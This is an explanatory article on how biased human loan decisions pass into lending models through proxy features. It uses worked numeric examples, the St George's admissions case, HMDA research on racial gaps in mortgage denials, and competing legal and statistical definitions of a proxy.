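# Learned proxies for race and other protected attributes in lending models: how biased loan decisions become weights, and how those weights are found and removed

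## Loan decisions, protected attributes and models that copy people

Traditionally, a person decided whether to approve or deny a loan application. Since the 1980s, firms have also built decision-copying models, which imitate the staff who make these decisions. Developers fit such a model to past applications and the staff's decisions on them, so that it predicts the decision from the application. The model can work faster and more consistently than the staff it imitates. But if the staff treated applicants of one race worse than others, a model that accurately reproduces their decisions will tend to reproduce that treatment too.

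US law forbids lenders from basing credit decisions on certain characteristics, known as protected attributes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in housing transactions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later expansions cover every aspect of a credit transaction (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026, *Enforcing Fair Lending*).

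### From an application to a row of data

In a US mortgage application, the applicant submits pay stubs, tax returns and account statements, and a loan officer helps complete the form. The lender then runs the figures through an automated underwriting system, which estimates the risk of default and recommends for or against approval. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), a separate underwriting department, not the loan officer, makes the final decision and can depart from the software's recommendation in either direction. An underwriter may deny a loan because the appraisal came in low, or approve one because the applicant had a good explanation for a blemish in their credit history. The phrase "the loan officer's decision" therefore refers to the work of several people.

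Each loan decision is recorded as a row in a table, and each column that describes the application is a feature. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) models about two million mortgage applications from 2018 using a typical set of features: credit score, the ratio of loans to the property's value, the ratio of debt payments to income, income, property value, construction method, property type, number of units, state and county. One more column holds the outcome, 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial.

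The simplest model that can learn from such a table multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. That number is the feature's weight. An invented example with two features:

score = 2 + 0.02 × (credit score − 700) − 0.05 × (debt-to-income ratio − 40)

An applicant with a credit score of 680 and a debt-to-income ratio of 44% gets a model score of 2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.4. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns this into a probability of approval of about 80%. Training searches for the weights that make these probabilities best fit the recorded decisions. Suppose the table also had a column with a 1 for members of some ethnic group, and training gave it a weight of −0.8. An applicant from that group with the same finances would score 0.6, and the predicted probability of approval would fall to about 65%. Tenev's model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees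 and has no single weight per feature, but training also fits its numbers to the recorded decisions.

Much of the research on race and mortgage decisions uses HMDA data, the records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Congress passed the act in 1975 in response to redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods because of their residents' race or ethnicity. García and Garriga (2026) report in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* that the records cover about 95% of US mortgage activity. The records include denied applications as well as loans, and since 2018 they have also included debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and the underwriting software's recommendation. They also list applicants' race and ethnicity, so lenders have to ask for information that they must not use in the decision. Some of the race and ethnicity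 entries are a lender's guess from an applicant's appearance or surname, and about 15% of the applications in García and Garriga's sample have no valid entry.

The public HMDA files omit credit scores, but regulators' economists can see them in a confidential version. This explains much of the disagreement over how much lenders still discriminate. The newest public release covers 2025 and about 4,768 lenders, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *2025 HMDA modified loan application register data published* (2026).

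### Copying a decision and predicting repayment

Most credit scores predict whether a borrower will repay, rather than copying past lending decisions. Their developers fit them to earlier borrowers' payment records. The main mortgage underwriting systems work this way too. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, the most widely used, relies on a statistical model of default and is not allowed to consider race or proxies for it such as zip code.

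A model trained to copy loan decisions and a model trained to predict repayment can use identical features and differ only in the outcome column. This difference matters when an underwriter, out of prejudice, turned down an applicant who would have repaid. The decision-copying model is trained with the denial as the correct answer, so predicting "approve" counts as an error. The repayment model has no outcome to learn from for this applicant, because nobody made the loan.

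That gap in the repayment data is one reason to model decisions instead. A lender knows its decision on every completed application but learns about repayment only for the people it approved. Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, chose approvals as his outcome for this reason. He suggests that a lender might automate approvals with a model that mimics its past underwriting. Alternatively, a lender or regulator could use the model as a baseline and look into decisions that depart from it, for quality control or to check compliance with fair lending law. This second use would miss discriminatory denials that fit the lender's usual pattern, because the baseline is built on that pattern. Tenev names no lender that uses a model in either way.

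Documented systems of this kind date back to at least 1988, when Collins, Ghosh and Scofield trained a set of neural networks on the past judgments of mortgage insurance underwriters, the people who decide whether to insure a lender against a borrower's default. (A neural network is a model that computes weighted sums in layers, each using the results of the one before.) The system largely agreed with the underwriters on applications it had not seen in training. Underwriters often disagreed with one another and applied their own guidelines inconsistently, and where the networks and an underwriter differed, the networks' answer was usually closer to the guidelines. A model fitted to many people's decisions averages out their individual quirks, but not the habits that most of them share.

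A few years later General Electric put a system of this family into daily use. Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe (1995), in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, describe how the company's mortgage insurance arm tried neural networks and dropped them before settling on a hybrid. Experts split the decision into parts, such as the applicant's assets, and for each part wrote sample cases with the opinion they would give. An algorithm used these examples to calculate how much "evidence" each fact should carry, a number that works as a weight. The developers rejected ordinary scoring on repayment history, partly because it handled mitigating circumstances badly and could not explain a recommendation beyond giving a score. They still wanted the system to include lessons from past delinquencies, so GENIUS did not purely copy people's habits. But their main measure of success was agreement with practicing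 underwriters, who in the first month agreed with 98% of its recommendations to approve. Over two years it handled about 800,000 applications.

High agreement is reassuring only if the people were right.

### The St George's admissions program

The clearest documented precedent for a copied bias comes from medical school admissions rather than lending. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce this work and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

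The national application form had no question about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program used the deduced race and the applicant's sex in a score that decided who got an interview. Women and members of ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview than others, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was "already in the system."

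Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, later described on his blog how he found out. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised the problem internally. His manager told him to keep it confidential, in part so that Collier, who was known for his work on discrimination, would not hear of it. Collier had noticed handwritten numbers on the forms of the students he interviewed and wrote four letters to the dean about how the school chose its students. The one reply he got did not address his concerns.

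In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open office where Evans was processing applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. Entering the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian gave 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. Because Collier changed both characteristics at once, the 18-point difference does not show how much each contributed, though Evans told him that the program penalized ethnicity much more heavily than sex. When Franglen came in and Collier told him that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

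Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told the House of Commons that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had changed its procedures (UK Parliament, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down. The commission criticized the staff, many of whom did not know what the program contained. It also recommended that the national form ask about racial origin, because nobody could monitor a school's decisions without that information. American mortgage lenders had already been required to collect such information for years.

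Two features of the case limit how far it applies to modern lending models. Franglen adjusted the program by hand, whereas an algorithm sets the weights in a modern model. Ethnicity was also an explicit input, so anyone who read the program could find the penalty. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that about 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster medical school, and that St George's had a better record than most of its London rivals. This suggests that the underlying bias was ordinary for its time. St George's differed in having a program that someone could run twice on the same applicant, changing only the ethnicity.

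### How much human mortgage decisions still differ by race

A model can copy bias from mortgage decisions only if the decisions are biased, as they very probably were in the early 1990s. Munnell and colleagues collected detailed files on Boston-area applicants and found that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than comparable White applicants.

The best recent evidence puts the figure much lower. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential HMDA data from 2018 and 2019 on nearly nine million applications that had gone through one of the three main underwriting systems. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. Among applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points after further controls for credit score, debt, income, loan size, county, lender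 and other factors. With the same controls, the gap was 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants.

They then asked whether even these remaining gaps reflect discrimination, which they define as treating applicants with the same risk differently. HMDA data lack some things that an underwriter sees, such as cash reserves, so the economists measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with its White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. They think this is because strict lenders set higher requirements on factors missing from the data, and minority applicants fail to meet them more often. The 2025 version in the *Journal of Finance* also concludes that unobserved factors explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

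The argument is stronger for Black applicants than for the other groups. The underwriting software, which does not consider race, recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than for White applicants with identical HMDA data, so it must have detected some additional risk. For Hispanic and Asian applicants that difference was close to zero, yet lenders still denied them more often. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or failed verification, and the economists acknowledge that this could reflect lenders giving these applicants less help with the paperwork.

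Other estimates are larger than this one, mostly because they use different controls. García and Garriga study more than 30 million home purchase applications from the public files for 2018 to 2024. They find denial rates of 27.2% for Black applicants and 12.1% for White applicants, and a gap of 7.8 percentage points after controls. They have no credit scores, and they warn that the remaining gap probably includes differences in creditworthiness as well as possible differences in treatment. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes an earlier study in which lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minorities about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers attributed 0.74 to 1.3 million rejections between 2009 and 2015 to human bias. Bhutta and colleagues object that this study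 also lacked credit scores, and in their own data the unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at online lenders than elsewhere.

A newer finding is harder to explain by hidden risk. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) used data that included the dates of lenders' actions and an identifier for each loan officer. After controls that included credit scores and software recommendations, Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points below White applicants' in the first week of the month, and the gap was zero in the last week. For hidden risk to produce this pattern, the difference in risk between Black and White applicants would have to disappear by the end of each month. Loan officers' monthly quotas, which are common, could explain it better, and the gap narrowed by more, 3 to 3.3 percentage points, among officers who had made few loans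 the month before.

For approved loans, HMDA data give the closing date, not the approval date, and many borrowers like to close at the end of the month to save on prepaid interest. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that such motives explain less than half of the change, and probably about a quarter. They also cite survey evidence that Black borrowers more often have to refile paperwork, correct credit errors or have the property reassessed. These files take more effort from loan officers, who have more reason to make that effort when a quota is due. If they are right, some of the gap comes from applications that loan officers didn't work to get approved. A model trained on the outcomes would still be given those applications labeled as denials.

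The paper replaces an earlier one by the same economists that had "Estimate Discrimination" in its title. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2023 version that started from a gap of 7 points, without controls for credit score, and attributed at least half of it to unequal treatment. The two groups now roughly agree that the remaining gap is about 2 points for Black applicants, but they disagree about its cause.

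An average of 2 points can hide large differences between lenders. For each of the three minority groups that Bhutta and colleagues examined, at least ten of the 100 largest lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more. Maury and colleagues, who compiled fair lending cases from 1991 to 2023, found that banks that faced legal action had denied Black applicants 3 points more often than their local competitors did. After the settlements, these banks cut their denial rate for Black applicants by nearly 4 points, and the change lasted at least four years. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the additional loans went to creditworthy borrowers. A model trained on a lender's own files learns to copy that lender's decisions, so the national average is a poor guide to how much bias the model could learn.

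## How biased decisions become weights

An invented example shows how a penalty passes from people's decisions into a model. A lender has 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, all equally creditworthy. Its loan officers approved 80% of A's applicants and 60% of B's. The applicants live in two neighborhoods, North, with 400 from A and 100 from B, and South, with 100 from A and 400 from B. Within each group, the officers approved residents of North and South at the same rate, and the applications are otherwise identical.

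The lender fits a linear model to these decisions by least squares, which chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predictions and recorded decisions as small as possible. For applicants whom the model cannot tell apart, the best prediction is the share of them that the officers approved. With columns for both group and neighborhood, the result is

predicted approval = 0.80 − 0.20 × (1 if the applicant belongs to B)

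Neighborhood gets a weight of zero because it adds nothing to the prediction once the model includes group. The weight on group now captures the officers' discrimination in a single number that anyone who inspects the model can read, as with the penalty in the St George's program.

The law prohibits using group as an input, so the lender deletes that column and refits the model. Only neighborhood is left to explain the decisions.

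| Neighborhood | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Officers' approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 320 + 60 = 380 | 76% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 80 + 240 = 320 | 64% |

The new model is

predicted approval = 0.76 − 0.12 × (1 if the applicant lives in South)

The officers penalized applicants from B and ignored where people lived, but the model lowers an applicant's score by 0.12 for living in South. An applicant from A who lives in South scores 0.64, although the officers approved such people 80% of the time. An applicant from B who lives in North scores 0.76, well above the officers' 60% approval rate for such people.

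### The omitted-variable formula

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. When a column that influenced the outcome is missing, the columns that correlate with it take over part of its weight. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the formula for a linear model with one remaining feature:

added weight = penalty on the group × Cov(feature, group) / Var(feature)

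The covariance, Cov, measures how much the feature and group membership vary together, and the variance, Var, measures how much the feature varies by itself. For a yes-or-no feature such as living in South, the ratio Cov/Var is the difference in B's share between the two neighborhoods. B makes up 80% of South's applicants and 20% of North's, so the ratio is 0.6, and −0.20 × 0.6 = −0.12.

The feature may also have a good reason to be in the model. In an example Žliobaitė invented, employers pay a base salary of 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. Immigrants in the data have less education on average. A model fitted to ten such salaries without the immigrant column gives a base of 602 and 128 per year of education. The extra 28 is part of the immigrant penalty, so the model overstates how much education affects salary. Credit score or income could pick up extra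 weight in a lending model in the same way.

Collecting more data does not help, because the distortion comes from the pattern in the data, not from sampling error. According to Žliobaitė, it disappears only if the penalty is zero or the feature is unrelated to the group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces the idea back at least to a report in which the Federal Trade Commission warned that a variable in a model can act as a statistical proxy for the race, ethnicity or income that its developers left out.

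### How much of the bias comes back

Deleting the column reduced the gap between the groups from the officers' 20 points to 7.2, or 36% of its original size. Among A's applicants, 80% live in North and 20% in South, so their average prediction is 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.736. The average for B's applicants is 0.664.

That percentage follows from how well neighborhood predicts group. An applicant from South has a 0.8 probability of belonging to B, and an applicant from North has a probability of 0.2. The model without the group column gives the same predictions as one that charges each applicant the penalty in proportion to that probability:

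South: 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.64

North: 0.80 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.76

The probability of belonging to B averages 0.68 over B's applicants and 0.32 over A's. Multiplying the difference of 0.36 by 20 points gives the 7.2 points.

This difference has a familiar name. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Gronau, in *A Useful Interpretation of R2 in Binary Choice Models*, points out that when a linear model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, R-squared equals the difference between the average predicted probabilities of the two groups. Here the outcome is membership in B, so:

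gap that comes back = officers' penalty × R-squared from predicting group with the model's features

This happens even if the lender never predicts anyone's group. The rule is exact for a linear model fitted by least squares when the officers penalized every member of B equally, and it is a rough guide for other models. It also holds when some of the features are legitimate, and the returning penalty then adds to any gap those features produce.

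Each added feature that helps predict group therefore restores more of the bias. Suppose the lender adds a second feature to the table that is as informative as neighborhood. It applies to 80% of B's applicants and 20% of A's, and within each group it is unrelated to where people live. R-squared rises to 0.53 and the gap in predictions rises to 10.6 points. With ten such features in a linear model, R-squared is 0.85 and the gap is 17 points, so the model has recovered most of the information the lender deleted.

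*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this kind of substitution redundant encoding, which it defines as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Redlining is the best-known form. The encoding can work without anyone noticing it, and it can be spread over months or years of someone's online activity.

Mortgage files contain a lot of this kind of information. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis used the Boston files that Munnell and colleagues had collected, with more than 40 variables per applicant, to predict protected attributes from everything else in the file. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the area's median and 0.9 for marital status. An AUC does not measure how much bias a proxy restores. In the invented example, neighborhood predicts group with an AUC of 0.80 but brings back only 36% of the penalty.

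Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs can leave its output almost unchanged. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender from Adult, a standard data set for predicting income, barely changed the models' accuracy or the ratio between women's and men's rates of favorable predictions. Adult records incomes, not anyone's decisions, so this result is evidence of how much the other columns reveal about gender and does not show that a model copied a biased official.

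The bias also becomes harder to see as it returns. With one feature, South has a weight of −0.12. With two features, each has a weight of about −0.09, and with ten, about −0.03, though the total effect keeps growing. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) argues that removing race makes a model's bias harder to detect and correct because the bias is no longer in one place. Where the bias ends up can also depend on the training method. When two features carry the same information, ridge regression, a variant that discourages large weights, splits the weight evenly between them. Lasso regression, which tends to set weights to exactly zero, may put all of the weight on either one, according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* A weight of zero on neighborhood therefore doesn't show that the penalty is gone.

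### What a cutoff adds

The model produces only probabilities, so the lender needs a cutoff to turn them into decisions. Suppose it approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.70, the officers' overall approval rate. It then approves everyone in North and no one in South, which means 400 of A's 500 applicants (80%) and 100 of B's 500 (20%). That 60-point gap is three times the officers' gap.

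Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give a more extreme example in *Mind the Gap*. A company has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. A model with gender as its only input predicts 0.51 for each man and 0.49 for each woman. If the company hires everyone who scores above 0.50, it hires every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim split the gap in decisions into the part present in the scores and the part the cutoff adds. For the two neighborhoods, the scores account for 7.2 points and the cutoff adds 52.8.

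The gap in the lending example grows partly because the lender approves fewer people, 500 instead of 700. If the lender kept the total at 700 by approving all of North's applicants and a random 200 of South's 500, it would approve 88% of A's applicants and 52% of B's. That 36-point gap is smaller, but still larger than before, because the model concentrates in South the denials that the officers had spread over both neighborhoods.

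A cutoff can also shrink a gap. With a cutoff of 0.50, the lender approves all 1,000 applicants and the gap disappears. The result depends on how many people score near the cutoff. The example is extreme because everyone's finances are the same, whereas real applicants' finances vary. Someone whose finances justify a score of 0.95 is still above 0.70 after losing 12 points for living in South, so the learned penalty changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff.

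Evidence from mortgage data is mixed. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained a logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the credit example above, on lenders' decisions in the public HMDA data for 2019. Lenders approved 18.1% of Black applicants and 39.6% of others, while the model approved 11.1% and 33.7%. The ratio between the two approval rates fell from 0.46 to 0.33, which the paper calls amplified bias, but the gap grew only from 21.5 to 22.6 percentage points. The ratio fell because the model lowered both approval rates by similar amounts, which was a larger proportional drop for Black applicants, whose rate was lower to begin with. Only 38% of the applications in this data set count as approved, far fewer than the denial rates in García and Garriga's study would imply, so these approval rates are a poor guide to lending in general.

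Using controlled experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) suggests that models amplify a bias mainly when a person's or item's group is easier to recognize than the category the model is supposed to predict. If the same holds in lending, amplification would be more likely where officers' decisions are hard to predict from the file but applicants' race is easy to infer from it.

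### Legitimate effects and missing factors

So far, the example has given a careful lender no reason to treat South differently. Suppose homes there have a higher flood risk, which properly lowers approvals by 5 points for both groups. The officers now approve 80% of A's applicants and 60% of B's in North, and 75% and 55% in South. With group as an input, the model separates the effects of group and flood risk, giving B a weight of −0.20 and South a weight of −0.05. Without group, it predicts approval rates of 0.76 in North and 0.59 in South, so South's weight is −0.17.

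Flood risk accounts for 5 points of that weight and the officers' prejudice for 12, but the model contains only the total. The weight would be the same if the legitimate effect were 17 points and the officers didn't discriminate, or if there were no legitimate effect and the officers penalized B's applicants by about 28 points. If the lender deletes neighborhood to remove the prejudice, it also loses the information about floods. The lender can tell these cases apart only by using data on group, for instance by comparing A's applicants in South with A's applicants in North.

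Even data on group may not show whether the officers discriminated. Suppose they ignored group but considered cash reserves, which the table leaves out. If B's applicants had smaller reserves, and this alone lowered their approval rate to 60%, the table would be the same as in the original example, and South would again get a weight of −0.12. This time the applicants are not equally creditworthy and the labels are unbiased, but neighborhood stands in for reserves because it correlates with group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works through a similar problem in models that screen applicants, where features that shift with gender can stand in for a relevant feature that the model lacks. It concludes that this kind of omission and label bias often look the same in practice. The economists who disagree about the last 2 points of the Black-White gap in mortgage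 approvals face the same difficulty.

### When officers penalize the neighborhood itself

Officers can also discriminate without looking at an applicant's group. Suppose they approve 80% of applicants from North and 60% from South, regardless of group, because most people in South belong to B. A model fitted to these decisions gives South a weight of −0.20. If the table includes a column for group, that column's weight is zero, and deleting it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

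The officers now approve 76% of A's applicants and 64% of B's. The gap is smaller than before because their penalty now applies to the 100 members of A in South and no longer applies to the 100 members of B in North. But the model reproduces all 12 points of this gap, compared with only 36% of the gap in the original example, because the officers penalized neighborhood itself, which is still in the table. With a cutoff of 0.70, the lender again approves 80% of A and 20% of B, a gap five times as large as the officers'.

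A model can reproduce the officers' biased denials without data on the exact boundary they used. Tenev added denials to real mortgage data in the census tracts with the largest Hispanic populations. His model repeated many of those denials, even though the smallest geographic area in its inputs was the county.

### Combinations that a linear model misses

A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it cannot recover information about group membership when that information lies in a combination of features. *Fair Adversarial Networks* (2020) makes the general point that a variable can seem unrelated to a protected attribute and still reveal it through an interaction with another variable.

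A small change to the example shows this. Each neighborhood now has 250 applicants from each group, and the table also records whether the property is a house or a condominium. B's applicants mostly want houses in South (200) or condominiums in North (200), with 50 in each of the other two combinations. A's preferences are the reverse. Neither neighborhood nor property type now predicts group on its own. The officers again approve 80% of A and 60% of B.

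A linear model gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.70 for everyone. A decision tree sorts applicants by a sequence of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome for each final set. Splitting on both neighborhood and property type produces four sets. One contains the applicants for houses in South, 80% of whom are from B. The tree predicts an approval rate of 0.64 for this set and for condominiums in North, and 0.76 for the other two sets, which restores the 7.2-point gap between the groups.

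A neural network can do the same with two intermediate quantities. Write S for 1 if the property is in South and H for 1 if it is a house, and let max(0, …) replace any negative number with zero:

first quantity = max(0, S + H − 1), which is 1 only for a house in South

second quantity = max(0, 1 − S − H), which is 1 only for a condominium in North

predicted approval = 0.76 − 0.12 × (first quantity + second quantity)

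The penalty now depends on two numbers that the network computes, and neither is a column in the lender's table. Someone who checked each input separately for a correlation with group would find none.

Such perfect balance is unlikely in real data. More often, each feature is a weak signal of group, and a flexible model combines several into a stronger one. Flexible models also tend to make predictions that differ more between applicants. Gillis compared a simple regression on four variables with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that used every variable except race. The forest's predictions of default risk were more spread out. The two models differed in both type and number of variables, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from flexibility.

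### When the bias does not carry over

Tenev gives two reasons why a model might fail to reproduce its trainers' bias. The model may be too rigid to separate the groups, as the linear model was with houses and condominiums. Or the groups may be so alike in the available features that no model could separate them.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested the second possibility on seven data sets, including one on credit risk. In the training data, they changed favorable outcomes to unfavorable ones for members of a disadvantaged group. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. Their main measure was the difference between the groups in how often people with truly favorable outcomes received favorable predictions. They also measured how well the other features predicted group membership.

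The gap grew most in data sets where the other features predicted group membership well. In the Adult data, where the AUC for gender was 0.93, flipping a fifth of women's favorable outcomes raised the gap from 8 points to 21, and flipping all of them raised it to 55. In a set of chest X-rays, where the AUC for gender was above 0.99, flipping every such label raised the gap from 1 point to 48. In two data sets where the AUC for race was below 0.7, flipping every such label made no statistically significant difference. The credit data fell in between, with an AUC of 0.79 for being 25 or younger and a gap that rose from 7 points to 25.

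These data sets differ in many ways besides how well they predict group, so comparing them is weak evidence on its own. Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most correlated with group, one at a time, from Adult and one of the data sets with a low AUC. In both, the flipped labels had less effect as group became harder to predict.

A model that cannot tell the groups apart still learns from the unfair denials. If each neighborhood in the original example had 250 applicants from each group, and the table held no other information, the model would predict 0.70 for everyone. B's applicants would do 10 points better than they did with the officers, and A's would do 10 points worse. The officers' penalty would remain in the model's starting value, which applies to everyone. Ceccon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the credit data and the two data sets with a low AUC, where bias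 against the disadvantaged group also made the model miss more people in the other group who deserved a favorable prediction.

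## When a feature counts as a proxy

A lender that wants to keep race out of a model has to decide which columns are proxies for it. In the flood-risk example, neighborhood was only partly a proxy, because 5 of the 17 points an applicant lost for it were legitimate. Researchers and regulators have proposed several definitions of a proxy, which give different results for some of the most common features in lending. Some definitions are based only on the link between the feature and the group, while others also take into account the outcome the model predicts or how the model computes its prediction.

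### What a feature reveals

Under the broadest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Income and credit scores differ on average between racial groups, so a lender that dropped every correlated feature would have little left to judge applicants by. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) points out that the history of US credit regulation generally supports the use of such features.

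*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower idea, proxy capacity, which is the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the feature. The paper illustrates this with the Adult data set, which records each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are men.

A single score for the whole column hides this. Weerts and colleagues calculated its mutual information with sex, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It came to 0.271, on a scale where 0 means that the variables are unrelated and 1 that they are interchangeable. The score is low because other categories, such as "not in family," contain many men and many women. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore measures capacity at a feature's most revealing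 value or range of values:

capacity = the largest value of P(group | feature = x), over all x

The probability that an applicant listed as "husband" is a man is almost exactly 1. Length of credit history also predicts age better at some values than at others. An applicant with a 30-year history is almost certainly over 45, while an applicant with a one-year history could be almost any age.

A proxy can be simple, where one feature reveals the group, or complex, where several features reveal it together. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that started admitting girls in a certain year. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance alone reveals little about an applicant's gender, but attendance combined with a graduation year before girls were admitted identifies the applicant as a man.

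Checking columns one by one can miss such proxies, as with the houses and condominiums. Kumar and colleagues report that Gillis found that the variables in HMDA data together predict race better than ZIP code does. Gillis concluded that regulators should judge a model by its outcomes instead of trying to eliminate individual proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well a whole file predicts the group by training a second model on every feature. But a lender cannot tell from a high score which column to drop.

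Capacity also describes the data, so a column that reveals the group perfectly has full capacity even if the model doesn't use it. Weerts and colleagues note that a photograph usually reveals a person's skin color, but a system that analyzes photographs may not use that information.

### Predicting only through the group

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board took a different approach in a 2007 study of credit scoring, which Kumar and colleagues quote. They reasoned that if a credit characteristic predicts repayment solely because it stands in for demographics, it should stop predicting repayment in a model that controls for demographics, or in one fitted to a single group. Write X for the feature, Z for the group and Y for repayment. A feature associated with Z is then a proxy if

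P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

In words, once the group is known, the feature adds nothing.

Prince and Schwarcz, two legal scholars, define a proxy similarly. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains their definition with one of their examples. A life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because members are likely to carry the gene. If the insurer already knew who carried it, membership would not improve its predictions.

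Credit scores pass this test. The Federal Reserve's economists found that credit characteristics still predicted repayment in a demographically neutral model, and concluded that they were not proxies for race or ethnicity. Length of credit history passes if, among people of the same age, those with longer histories are better at repaying. So does "husband," if married men repay more reliably than other men, even though the word identifies men with near certainty. (A lender would still have a problem with it, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately protects marital status.)

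ZIP code probably passes too, and Hellman considers this a flaw in the definition. She imagines a bank whose algorithm has no data on race and predicts repayment from ZIP code, and this disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP code is related to wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict repayment among borrowers of one race. The definition therefore misses a case many people would call redlining.

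The word "solely" causes much of the trouble. In the flood-risk example, neighborhood kept part of its weight when the model also included group, so it would not count as a proxy, even though most of its original weight came from the officers' prejudice. A lender could instead report how much the weight shrinks when the model controls for group. That works for a linear model, the kind the Federal Reserve studied. Kumar and colleagues explain that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a single variable's importance in more complex models.

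Another version holds credit risk constant instead of group membership. Bartlett and colleagues, quoted by Kumar and colleagues, consider a variable illegitimate if it is still significantly correlated with race or ethnicity after accounting for the fundamentals of credit risk. ZIP code could easily fail this test but pass the Federal Reserve's, since people with the same finances but different races often live in different places. However, lenders can't observe all the fundamentals, so a remaining correlation may reflect an unmeasured risk factor.

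### What the model uses

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) breaks a model's calculation into steps, each involving one or more inputs. A model has proxy use if the result of some step is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final output.

Their main example is a bank that serves four ZIP codes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. If the bank approves applicants only from the two mostly White ZIP codes, the step that sorts the ZIP codes is a proxy for race, and it decides the outcome. If the bank instead approves applicants from one mostly White and one mostly Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban, there is no proxy use. ZIP code can predict race equally well in both cases, but the second rule sorts applicants in a way unrelated to race.

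In a third version, the bank still sorts by race but evens out its approvals by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and would probably decline. Race and approval are no longer associated, so a comparison of approval rates would show no difference. Datta and colleagues still count this as proxy use, because the racial sorting step is in the program and affects its decisions.

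They require the association to run in both directions, so that the step's result predicts the group and the group predicts the result. Otherwise, almost any model with enough inputs would be guilty, since the inputs taken together usually reveal the group. For a step with result X, they measure the association as

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known, H(Z | X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated step. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the step's result is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. An auditor sets a minimum association and a minimum influence.

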